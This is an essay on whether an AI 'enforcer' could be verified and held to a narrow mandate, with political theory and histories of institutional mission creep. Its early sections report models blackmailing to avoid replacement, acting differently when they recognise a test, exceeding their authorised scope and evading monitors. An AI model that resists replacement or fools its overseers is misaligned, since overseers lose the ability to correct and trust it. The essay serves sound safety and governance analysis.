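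Other staged tests have gone better. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no instances.

Critics object that some staged tests push a model towards the bad option. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and many resorted to blackmail. Lynch told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers had closed off alternatives until the harmful choice looked best, although a model could always have accepted being replaced. The objection is fair when the results are used to predict how an office assistant will behave. It is weaker for an enforcer, whose opponents will deliberately put it in difficult positions.

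Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a more serious problem. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. AISI says it cannot rule out that more recent models also behave differently because they recognise a test. If they do, a perfect score may show only that the enforcer stays within its scope when it recognises a test.

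Mythos 5 had almost the opposite problem. It treated real people as simulated and carried on. An enforcer that did this might raid a real laboratory in the belief that it was a drill. More realistic tests help with the first problem but may worsen the second, because a system that has met many convincing simulations has more reason to doubt that anything is real.

The most important situation to test is one where the enforcer could disobey everyone and get away with it. Testers can only simulate that situation, and a system far more capable than they are would probably notice the simulation.

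### What developers report

Developers know the most about their own models because they can study the training and watch the models at work inside the company, but they also have the most to gain from a favorable test result.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. It also reports another test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

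AISI's September simulations ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Both results may be correct, because the tests posed different temptations under different conditions. But a model that "never" exceeded its scope in one test did so 29.2 per cent of the time in another, so a designer who saw only the first result would have badly misjudged it.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. A fall in the number of flags is therefore slightly weaker evidence that the model is staying within its assigned scope.

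Later in September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer's own tests can evidently lead it to withhold a product. OpenAI could do this because the model had not been released and nobody depended on it, whereas an enforcer in office would already be deployed and relied on.

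In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*. Both can be true because a more capable model can misbehave less often and still do more harm when it does. Before the July incident, Anthropic had also rated the behaviour of Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the later incidents.

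These ratings are meant for commercial models with safeguards, monitoring and a company that can withdraw them, not for a system that nobody can withdraw.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If this result holds more widely, developers may be able to correct known failures quickly, but they would have to find each one while they could still correct it.

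### How many clean runs would be enough

Suppose an enforcer passes all of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p* per test, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* (because −ln 0.05 is about 3). Testers would therefore need about three million tests with no failures to show that the rate is below one in a million. If they saw one failure, they would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

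The table applies this to the camera system described earlier, with 8.2 million alarms a day, or about three billion decisions a year. The first two rows use the same numbers of runs as AISI's exercise and OpenAI's simulation, although both had failures.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 1 in 41 | 73 million |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 165,000 |
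| 3 million | 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 175 billion | 1 in 58 billion | 0.05 |

Most of these failures would be minor, and people could correct them. A designer could reserve the strictest standard for irreversible failures, such as disabling the overseers, but these are also the hardest to simulate convincingly in a test.

If the role is permanent, testers must also show that the system will stay reliable over time. To be reliable for a century, it could have a serious failure rate of only about 0.01 per cent a year, and demonstrating that would take some 30,000 system-years without a serious failure. Testers could run 30,000 copies for one year, but this would not reveal failures that appear only in the tenth year, perhaps after the original overseers have retired or technology has developed in ways the mandate doesn't cover.

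The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble deployment, that runs are independent and that the system stays the same. The two rankings of Astra and Sol show how much the first assumption matters. The runs in the Hugging Face attack were not independent, because the 700 agents influenced one another, so their behavior is closer to one failure than to 700. Retraining changes the system, so the count has to start again each time developers do it. Neyman's night watchman keeps improving itself, so it would soon differ from the system that passed the tests.

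OpenAI accepts the general point in its documentation for Astra, which says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Other industries have faced this difficulty. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such a rate for software by testing alone. Engineers also analyse how each part can fail and add independent backups. Nobody yet understands large neural networks well enough to analyse their parts this way, and copies of one model make poor backups because they share its flaws. If researchers learned to read a model's goals directly, far fewer tests might be enough.

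### What a test for an enforcer would include

Given the incidents of 2026, the most informative tests would be assignments the enforcer cannot complete within its mandate. It passes if it stops and reports the failure. In other tests, evaluators should put it in situations the mandate does not mention, tell it plainly that an action would harm real people, or have its legitimate overseers order it to stand down just before it succeeds.

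Evaluators independent of the developer should run these tests, set the pass mark in advance, and investigate every failure before testing resumes. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for investigations into whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, The Decoder reports. Without those answers, a developer might train the enforcer to pass one test but leave the cause of the failure in place.

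Some failures will appear only in real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour appeared during monitored use inside Anthropic, after an initial 24-hour review. It recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. An AI enforcer could also be given authority in stages, first working as an analyst for human inspectors, then directing inspections itself, and gaining control of any force only after years of good conduct.

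Each of these stages would produce better evidence than a simulation, and people could still reverse them. The final stage, in which the enforcer becomes too strong for anyone to overrule, cannot be tested beforehand. A system that has behaved well for decades under human control may have done so because people could switch it off. Designers who cannot rule this out should keep the decisive force under human control, even though the enforcer will then be slower and the people controlling it may abuse their power.

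## Whether minimal states have stayed minimal

People who keep control of the enforcer's decisive force can also use it for more than the mandate allows. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether an ordinary state with a narrow mandate could keep to it. Much of the argument concerns Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known defence of the minimal, or night-watchman, state.

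### How a minimal state could arise

Nozick was answering anarchists who believe that every state violates rights, because it forces people to pay for it and suppresses anyone who offers rival protection. He imagines a world with no state, where people may enforce their own rights. They tend to judge their own cases generously and punish too harshly, which leads to feuds. A state then emerges in four steps:

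1. People form associations that defend any member who calls for help. Nobody wants to be on call all the time or to fight for a quarrelsome neighbour, so they start to hire agencies that investigate who is in the right.
2. Clients of different agencies come into conflict. One agency may win the fights and attract the loser's clients, or each may win near its own base. If they are evenly matched, they may agree on a common court of appeal. Nearly everyone in an area ends up under one dominant association or federation.
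3. Some independents still enforce their own rights. The dominant association punishes any of them who use unreliable or unfair procedures on its clients. It claims no right that other people lack, but only it is strong enough to act on its own judgement everywhere.
4. The independents can no longer deter the association's clients from wronging them. The association must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, and the cheapest way is to protect them too. It is now a minimal state.

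Nozick expects a near-monopoly in protection because the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else's protector is. Unlike a car, which is still useful when someone else has a better one, an army may not be useful if a rival's is stronger.

The compensation covers only the disadvantage the ban creates. Suppose protection costs $100 a year, and a poor independent used to spend $30 defending himself. If he can't spare any more, the association owes him the other $70.

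A minimal singleton could acquire similar duties beyond enforcing its few prohibitions. If it banned nuclear weapons, a state that gave them up would lose a means of deterring invasion, so on Nozick's principle the singleton would owe that state some protection.

### What the derivation leaves open

Nozick wanted to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, but he says little about whether it would stay minimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that the state, as a monopoly provider of protection, has no competitors to keep its prices down and its quality up, and that he never mentions constitutional checks that might do this instead.

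He does argue that a minimal state is the least attractive target for a takeover. Rich people seek influence over a state that can enrich them at others' expense, so they have little reason to seek it over a state without that power. This is a good argument for keeping subsidies and licences out of an enforcer's mandate. But it holds only if whoever captures the state is limited to the powers it is supposed to use. A faction that captured a minimal singleton would control a force strong enough to defeat every government, and could ignore the mandate.

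Nozick describes how a minimal state could grow into a larger one without violating rights. In his story, people sell shares in the right to make decisions about their own lives, until everyone owns a share in everyone else and they govern one another by majority vote. Nozick meant the story to make such a state unattractive, and he defended the minimal state as a framework for many kinds of voluntary community. But if the story is coherent, a state can begin legitimately, change only by legitimate steps, and still gain authority over everything.

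In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, an early reply to Nozick, the anarchist Roy Childs (1977) describes Nozick's process in reverse. If a new agency copies the dominant association's procedures and charges less, the association cannot call those procedures unreliable, so it has no grounds for a ban, and its monopoly gradually disappears. Cofone (2013), in *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo*, defends Nozick by treating security as a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it. Competing agencies may therefore supply too little of it.

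Childs's argument poses a problem for a minimal singleton, which has to suppress careful rivals as well as careless ones because two supreme enforcers could fight each other. It therefore cannot justify its monopoly by saying that everyone else's methods are unreliable. Its defenders would have to argue that competition between enforcers is itself too dangerous. That is plausible for engineered pandemics but less so for dangers that several states could manage.

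In an essay on the Mises Institute's website, the economist Murray Rothbard argues that no existing state arose in the way Nozick described, so none is justified, even if it later becomes minimal. Someone could reply that a state's present conduct matters more than its origins. Rothbard also expected states to outgrow their limits, because a state that monopolises force and final judgement decides disputes about its own powers. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick's justification fails at every step.

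### Why the limits might fail

The economist Anthony de Jasay developed the argument about self-judgement in *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (Cato Unbound, 2008). If a king controls all the armed force, only he can enforce a rule against himself. Dividing government into a legislature, an executive and courts does not solve this, because these bodies do not have separate armies. De Jasay compares a constitution to a chastity belt whose wearer can reach the key, because it delays violations without preventing them.

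He also thinks governments have a strong motive to use the key, because politicians win power by assembling a coalition and rewarding it at the losers' expense. He expects them to respect limits on things they don't much want to do, but to work around limits that threaten their hold on power.

De Jasay says in an interview quoted by Liberty Fund (2015) that requiring near-unanimity does not solve the problem either. If it takes two people to block a decision, everyone else can offer the poorer one a share of the richer one's money. The same tactic could defeat a rule requiring several independent groups to approve any change to an enforcer's mandate.

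James Buchanan, another economist, was more hopeful about constitutions but worried about a related danger, that a state meant to enforce rights would start deciding outcomes. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he distinguished the protective state, which enforces agreed rights like a referee, from the productive state, which decides what public goods to supply and who should pay for them. The two roles are hard to separate in practice because someone has to decide how much protection to provide. An enforcer whose only task is to prevent pandemics still makes that kind of decision when it chooses between inspecting laboratories and filming everyone.

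Buchanan and de Jasay used similar economic methods but reached opposite conclusions about constitutions, according to Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State*. As summarised in *No Salvation through Constitutions* (2015), de Jasay replied that people writing a constitution behave as they do in ordinary politics, so if interest groups corrupt legislation, they can corrupt the constitution too.

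The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Weakening the government to remove that danger would also remove the protection.

### Replies to the pessimists

Weingast thought citizens could escape the dilemma by resisting breaches together. Suppose two groups each have 8 units of wealth, and the ruler tries to take 3 from one of them. Resistance costs a group 1 unit and succeeds only if both groups resist. The targeted group ends up with 7 if the other group helps, 5 if it gives in, and 4 if it resists alone. The other group keeps all 8 by staying out, so it will help only if it expects to need help itself later.

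A constitution can make that help more likely by defining in advance what counts as a breach. Each group then knows when the other will resist, and a ruler who expects joint resistance may not attempt a breach. On this account, constitutional limits work because citizens can use them to coordinate, so a clear limit is much more useful than a vague one, such as a rule against "excessive" surveillance.

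Rulers may also want limits on themselves. In Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008), the political scientist Michael Munger points out that nobody wants to lend to a king who can refuse to repay. England's government could borrow much more easily after the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament firmer control over public finance. But Munger distinguishes limits on government from limited government. Parliament's control made the English state more trustworthy, and the state then borrowed and taxed far more than before.

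Exit is probably the reply de Jasay takes most seriously. High taxes drive away skilled people and capital, so a government that wants revenue over many years has a reason to restrain itself. Weingast's version of federalism uses the same pressure within a country. Regions make their own economic policy, and people and goods can move between them, so a region that takes too much loses both. The legal scholar Randy Barnett would go further and let people choose a legal system as they choose a phone company.

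These mechanisms could still restrain the governments beneath a minimal singleton, but would do little to restrain the singleton itself. It might not need to borrow, and nobody could move outside its territory. Joint resistance also becomes less attractive as the enforcer becomes stronger. If resistance by both groups succeeds with probability *s*, the targeted group can expect a payoff of 4 + 3*s* from resisting and 5 from giving in. Resistance is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is above one third, and *s* would be close to zero against an enforcer that can defeat every army at once.

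### A century of rising expenditure

Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht collected public spending figures for industrial countries in *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000). The table gives approximate shares of GDP for all levels of government.

| Year | Average of industrial countries | United States | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 11% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| 1913 | 13% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
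| 1937 | 23% | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| 1960 | 28% | 27% | 32% | 31% |
| 1980 | 43% | 31% | 43% | 60% |
| 1996 | 46% | 32% | 43% | 64% |

Average government spending as a share of GDP roughly quadrupled, and it rose in countries with very different constitutions. The share rose by about 15 percentage points between 1960 and 1980, but by only 3 over the next 16 years. It can also fall, as it did in Sweden, from a peak of nearly 70 per cent in the early 1990s to about half by the late 2010s.

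Spending is also an imperfect measure of power, as de Jasay concedes when he calls it the only quantitative measure available. The states of 1870 spent little, but many of them conscripted soldiers, ruled colonies and denied most adults the vote. In 1850 the US federal government had a tiny budget, yet it passed a law that forced people in free states to help return escaped slaves. Spending would be even less informative for an AI enforcer, because Bostrom's system of cameras on every person might be fairly cheap, and a limit on the enforcer's budget might not stop it from building one.

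### Crises and the ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew largely through wars and depressions. Under his ratchet hypothesis, a government takes on new powers in an emergency and gives up only some of them afterwards. The new agencies and legal precedents remain, and the public gets used to a larger state. Higgs cared more about this growth in authority than about growth in spending.

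The Second World War shows why the two can give different answers. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1948, so there was hardly any ratchet between 1940 and 1948. By 1953 the share was near 20 per cent, but the Korean War and the Cold War had begun, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the Second World War.

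The growth in the government's capacity to tax is clearer. Around 4 million Americans owed federal income tax before the war, and more than 40 million did by its end. In 1943 the government began requiring employers to deduct the tax from wages, and it still does.

Statistical tests give the ratchet hypothesis partial support. Karen Rasler and William Thompson found in 1985 that the largest wars had permanently raised spending and taxation in several major powers, but smaller wars usually had not. Dick Durevall and Magnus Henrekson studied Britain and Sweden over more than a century and concluded in 2011 that no single theory, including the ratchet, explained the growth of their governments. A ratchet is hard to test for because it means government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, and nobody can observe that alternative.

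For an enforcer, the evidence about authority matters more than the evidence about spending. Like the wage deductions, a camera network built to stop one engineered pandemic would cost little to keep running. Its overseers would have to deliberately dismantle it while people still remembered the pandemic.

### Enumerated powers in the United States

The US federal government is the closest large example of an authority with a narrow mandate. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and James Madison described them as "few and defined" while urging its ratification. The Tenth Amendment reserves all other powers to the states or the people. Much of the later growth in federal power depended on one item in the list, the power to regulate commerce among the states.

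Until the 1930s the Supreme Court often read this clause narrowly. In 1918, for example, it struck down a federal law against shipping goods made with child labour because it held that manufacturing was not commerce. The Court later blocked parts of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Roosevelt then won re-election in a landslide and threatened to add judges to the Court, which became much more permissive in 1937.

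In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court extended the new reading even to wheat that a farmer did not sell. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allowed to plant 11.1 acres of wheat under a federal programme to support prices. He planted 23 and said the extra wheat was for use on his own farm. The Court unanimously upheld his fine. It reasoned that Filburn's wheat alone made no noticeable difference to the national market, but if many farmers grew their own, they would buy less and prices would fall, so Congress could regulate wheat grown for a farmer's own use.

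Almost any activity affects commerce if enough people do it, so the Supreme Court's reasoning left very little outside Congress's mandate to regulate interstate commerce. In 1919, supporters of a national ban on alcohol thought they needed a constitutional amendment. In 1970 Congress banned cannabis with an ordinary law, and in 2005 the Court let it apply that law to patients growing their own plants for medical use.

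The Court found a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), after a student took a handgun to his school in San Antonio. The government argued that guns in schools lead to crime and worse education, which harm the economy. The Court replied, by five votes to four, that on this reasoning Congress could regulate anything, and struck down the federal ban on guns near schools. The Court had not found a law beyond the commerce power in nearly 60 years. Congress soon passed the ban again, limited to guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce, which almost all guns have.

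According to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Government*, listing powers has failed to limit the federal government. Barnett is less pessimistic in Cato Unbound's *Is Limited Government Possible?* (2008). He accepts that many of the original limits are gone, but notes that some survive and that Congress has not used all the power the Court would probably allow it. Elections and public opinion may explain that restraint better than the list of powers does.

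A power over everything that *affects* a listed subject is close to a general power, so a minimal singleton's mandate should cover only acts that are dangerous in themselves. If the enforcer could add up the effects of harmless acts, it could restrict a student's small AI model for the same reason the Court let Congress restrict Filburn's wheat. The body that interprets the mandate also needs to be independent of the enforcer. Presidents nominate Supreme Court judges and the Senate confirms them, so two branches of the federal government choose the people who decide how much power that government has.

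### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the usual example of a government that stayed small. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, public spending there was about a fifth of GDP or less, even as the city became rich. John Cowperthwaite, its financial secretary from 1961 to 1971, kept taxes low and was reluctant to intervene in business. The Basic Law, the city's constitution since Britain returned it to China in 1997, requires the government to aim for a balanced budget and keep spending in line with economic growth. Spending rose well above a fifth of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic.

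Hong Kong's government spent little but was not minimal. It owned nearly all the land and raised much of its revenue by leasing it. After a fire left more than 50,000 people homeless in 1953, it began a public housing programme that eventually housed nearly half the population. This fits Higgs's account of how crises expand government, although total spending remained low.

The colony also lacked the pressures that de Jasay describes. London appointed the governor, and voters could not directly elect any legislators until 1991, so politicians had little need to buy support with public money. Hong Kong may therefore show that officials insulated from voters can keep a government small if they want to, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they changed their minds.

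China promised in a 1984 treaty with Britain that Hong Kong would keep its rights and freedoms for 50 years. In 2020 China's government imposed a national security law on the city, and the authorities used it to jail opposition politicians and close newspapers. The formal limits on government power in Hong Kong depended on a more powerful government that could reinterpret them, and low spending and free trade did not protect people from that government.

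### How far the record applies to a singleton

Voters wanted much of the growth in spending. According to Tanzi and Schuknecht's figures, subsidies and transfers, such as pensions and unemployment benefits, rose from about 1 per cent of GDP in 1870 to about 23 per cent in the mid-1990s, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the total increase. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, in a reply to de Jasay summarised by Cato Unbound, argues that the welfare state prevails because most citizens think it is fair. In his view, people enforce moral rules more readily than constitutional conventions, so a limit that conflicts with popular morality will not last.

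Some Swiss cantons require a referendum on large new expenditures, which makes it possible to check how far spending exceeds what voters want. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann studied the cantons from 1890 to 2000 and found that these referendums reduced spending by about 12 per cent. Politicians apparently spend more than voters would approve directly, but the difference is small compared with a fourfold increase.

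The record is therefore weak evidence that governments escape their citizens' control, and better evidence that citizens will abandon a limit that keeps them from getting something they want. A minimal singleton might face fewer demands to expand its mandate, because states would still provide pensions. But American states could also provide welfare, and voters still turned to the federal government when the states ran short of money in the Depression. People would probably also ask a singleton to end a civil war if it could do so within hours.

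Few states began with a short, closed list of tasks, though international agencies often have. States also had rivals, and war gave them a reason to expand that a singleton, with no foreign enemies, would lack. But war also made rulers depend on taxpayers and soldiers, who could demand something in return. Britain, for instance, gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, after four years of mass mobilisation.

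Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, so they may be a better comparison. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over time and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. If Ross is right, an AI enforcer is a more worrying case than any oil state. Even a dictator with oil money needs soldiers who will follow orders, but an enforcer that ran its own robots and power stations could keep operating if every human refused to cooperate.

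## What happened to other institutions with narrow mandates

International agencies and surveillance laws resemble a minimal singleton more closely than national governments do, because they usually began with a specific written task. The table compares eleven of them. "Reinterpretation" means the institution took on new work while its founding text stayed the same.

| Institution | Founding mandate | Later activities | Who pushed the change | How it came about |
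|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Promote peaceful atomic energy and check that states do not divert it to weapons | Searching for undeclared nuclear work | Staff and member states, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme | Partly reinterpretation, partly a protocol that each state may refuse |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Verify the destruction of chemical weapons and investigate alleged use | Naming the perpetrators of attacks | A majority of member states, led by Britain, after attacks in Syria and Salisbury | A vote, without amending the convention |
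| UN Security Council | Respond to threats to international peace | Permanent rules for all states on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction | Its members, led by the United States, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Reinterpretation |
| World Bank | Finance reconstruction and development | Work on governance, corruption and climate | Its presidents, staff and main shareholders | Mostly reinterpretation |
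| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Keep exchange rates stable and lend to countries short of foreign currency | Advice and lending on social spending, gender and climate | Management, shareholders and financial crises | An amendment in 1978, then reinterpretation |
| British councils' surveillance powers | Covert surveillance for crime, public order and other listed purposes | Checking school applications and catching litterers | Council officials | Broad wording, which Parliament narrowed in 2012 |
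| Section 215 of the US Patriot Act | Obtain records for terrorism and intelligence investigations | Daily collection of millions of people's call records | The executive branch, with a secret court's approval | Reinterpretation, which Congress reversed in 2015 |
| UNESCO | Promote education, science and culture | Standards for bioethics | Staff | Reinterpretation |
| Nuclear-test-ban organisation | Detect nuclear explosions | Data for tsunami warnings | Member states, after the 2004 tsunami | A decision by members |
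| Universal Postal Union | Exchange mail between countries | Parcels and payments | Member states | Regular revision of its treaties |
| Antarctic Treaty system | Keep Antarctica peaceful and open to science | Protection of wildlife and a ban on mining | Member states | Separate new treaties |

Some of these institutions pursued their original goals in new ways, and others took on new goals. The designer of a minimal singleton has to guard against both, since an enforcer could move from inspections to cameras without adding a prohibition to its list.

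### Growth that the original task required

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors regularly visited. Keeping to its old methods would have satisfied the agency's mandate without achieving its purpose.

The agency's staff therefore sorted the remedies by whether existing agreements allowed them. Inspectors could start some, such as swabbing surfaces at declared sites for traces of enriched uranium, at once. Others needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it. More than 140 have done so. Iran applied it voluntarily for some years and stopped in 2021.

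An enforcer could copy the distinction between powers it already has and those it must request, but not each state's right to refuse, because states with something to hide would use that right.

The OPCW's new power was more controversial. Its inspectors could establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but the convention did not expressly let them say who. A joint body with the United Nations identified perpetrators in Syria from 2015 until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff do so. Russia objected that this went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's authority.

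A ban is hard to enforce if nobody may name the violator, so this growth probably served the original purpose. But there were 24 votes against the change, and a single one would have blocked a formal amendment. The majority avoided that stricter procedure by treating the change as a way of carrying out the existing convention. A minimal singleton's charter could prevent this by stating which changes count as amendments, though its drafters would have to anticipate the changes.

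The Security Council went further in 2001. Its binding demands had mostly concerned particular conflicts, but resolution 1373 required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004, resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Neither resolution has an end date. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) gives resolution 1540 as an example of the Council's fifteen members binding all other UN members without their consent.

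This is the closest precedent for a minimal singleton's prohibitions. It was quick, and it covered states that would never have signed a treaty. The Council could act because the UN Charter lets it decide for itself what threatens the peace, so it could use the same power to make laws on almost any subject. It has passed very few such laws, partly because any of the five permanent members can veto one.

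Resolution 1540 also gave the United Nations a reason to help governments write laws and control their borders. Sinclair (2015), in *State Formation, Liberal Reform, and the Growth of International Organizations*, argues that people have long justified the growth of international organizations as necessary for making modern states on a broadly Western model. An enforcer that relied on national police to monitor laboratories would have a similar reason to reform the police, and perhaps the courts, of any state that monitored laboratories badly.

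### New purposes under an old text

The World Bank's founding articles forbid it to interfere in politics and require it to consider only economic factors when it lends. In 1990 its chief lawyer advised that it could still deal with governance issues that directly affected the economy. By the late 1990s the Bank was campaigning against corruption, which its officials had once treated as a political matter.

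The IMF's members amended its articles in 1978, after the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed, but its later expansion needed no amendment. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) quotes a former senior official who said that the mandate had stayed the same but the definition of "macro-critical", meaning important to the whole economy, had changed. The difficulty, according to an Australian Treasury paper, is that "virtually every aspect of an economy can be said to be macro-economically relevant". The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning about Filburn's wheat.

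The IMF's managers also had a motive to expand its work. When fewer countries wanted loans in the 2000s, the managing director spoke of the need to "keep the IMF relevant", and senior officials promoted work on trade and oil, and later on climate and health. US Treasury officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump complained that the IMF was drifting from its mandate.

An institution can expand into a subject far from its original one. According to *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource*, UNESCO took the lead on bioethics although it had no relevant expertise and other organisations had a better claim to the subject. Its officials recruited outside experts, which worked because member states were not deadlocked over the issue. Sinclair's *To Reform the World* describes a similar pattern in three very different organisations, which expanded their powers over time without formally amending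 their treaties.

### Surveillance powers and their new uses

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. It covered ordinary crime and disorder as well as terrorism, though newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. In 2008, council officials in Poole secretly followed a couple and their children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Other councils used the Act against littering and dog fouling.

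A tribunal ruled in 2010 that Poole had acted unlawfully. Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval and, with a few exceptions, limited their covert surveillance to offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison. The original Act had given such broad powers to so many bodies that the councils hardly needed to stretch its meaning. An enforcer's mandate should therefore state who may use its recordings and for which prohibition.

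The US government expanded a surveillance power without changing its purpose. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and intelligence investigations. From 2006, a secret court let the National Security Agency (NSA) use it to collect call records from major phone companies every day, including those of millions of people who weren't suspected of anything. The law required the records to be relevant to an investigation, and the court accepted that all of them were, on the grounds that the agency needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered.

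The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. An official privacy board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

The replacement let the agency request only the records of approved targets and their contacts. In 2017 it had 40 targets and still received more than 500 million records, including duplicates. The agency gave up the programme by 2019, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it.

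Both countries reversed the expansion, so mission creep is not always permanent. But in each case the correction came from courts and a legislature that the surveillance agencies could not overrule. The American correction also depended on a leak. Before the leak, a secret interpretation of the mandate had lasted seven years, even though judges regularly reviewed it.

### Mandates that stayed narrow

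The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not, including the United States and China. A preparatory organisation in Vienna has already built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Its members also approved sending data to tsunami warning centres, an added function that restricts nobody. However, the organisation cannot inspect a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

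The Universal Postal Union has dealt with international mail since 1874. Its members revise its treaties at regular congresses, so they rarely need to stretch the meaning of the old text. Few people would gain much by taking the organisation over, and it cannot force a country to deliver letters.

The prohibitions in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 look much more like a minimal singleton's. The treaty forbids military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica, and it lets its leading members inspect one another's stations. They later added rules on seals, marine life and mining in separate agreements. Decisions require consensus, and there was no permanent secretariat until 2004. This suggests that a short list of prohibitions can last for decades without a central enforcer, at least where breaking them would bring little advantage, which is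 unlikely to be the case with advanced AI.

Some agencies stay small because governments keep them weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification, and in 2006 the members settled for a support unit with three staff. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget after the United States stopped paying in 2011. The United States did this to punish UNESCO for admitting Palestine as a member, and the decision had little to do with mission creep.

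These cases only weakly support the idea that a powerful enforcer would stay within a narrow mandate. The postal union and the Antarctic Treaty work reasonably well, but neither requires much coercion. The bodies meant to stop nuclear tests and biological weapons stayed narrow partly because states never gave them the powers they needed.

### Why agencies grow, and why states hold them back

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, use the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy to explain why these organisations expand. Officials have authority because they seem impartial and control expert knowledge. They also decide how to classify a problem, which can settle who should deal with it. Peacekeepers who classify hunger as a cause of war, as the world federalists did, can treat it as part of their job. On this account, an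 organisation can outgrow its mandate even if its officials are sincere and have no interest in power.

Principal-agent accounts treat member states as the principals and the organisation that acts for them as the agent. The agent knows more about its own work than the states do and may have different goals, such as a larger budget. States can cut its funds, replace its leaders, audit it or rewrite its instructions, but only if enough of them agree. If correcting an organisation takes seven votes out of ten, six members cannot correct one that the other four are happy with.

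Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, argues that states know this and protect themselves in advance. He calls their dilemma the Frankenstein problem. An organisation needs some power to be useful, but any power it has could be turned against its creators. Giving every member a veto would be safest, but it could remove most of the organisation's benefit.

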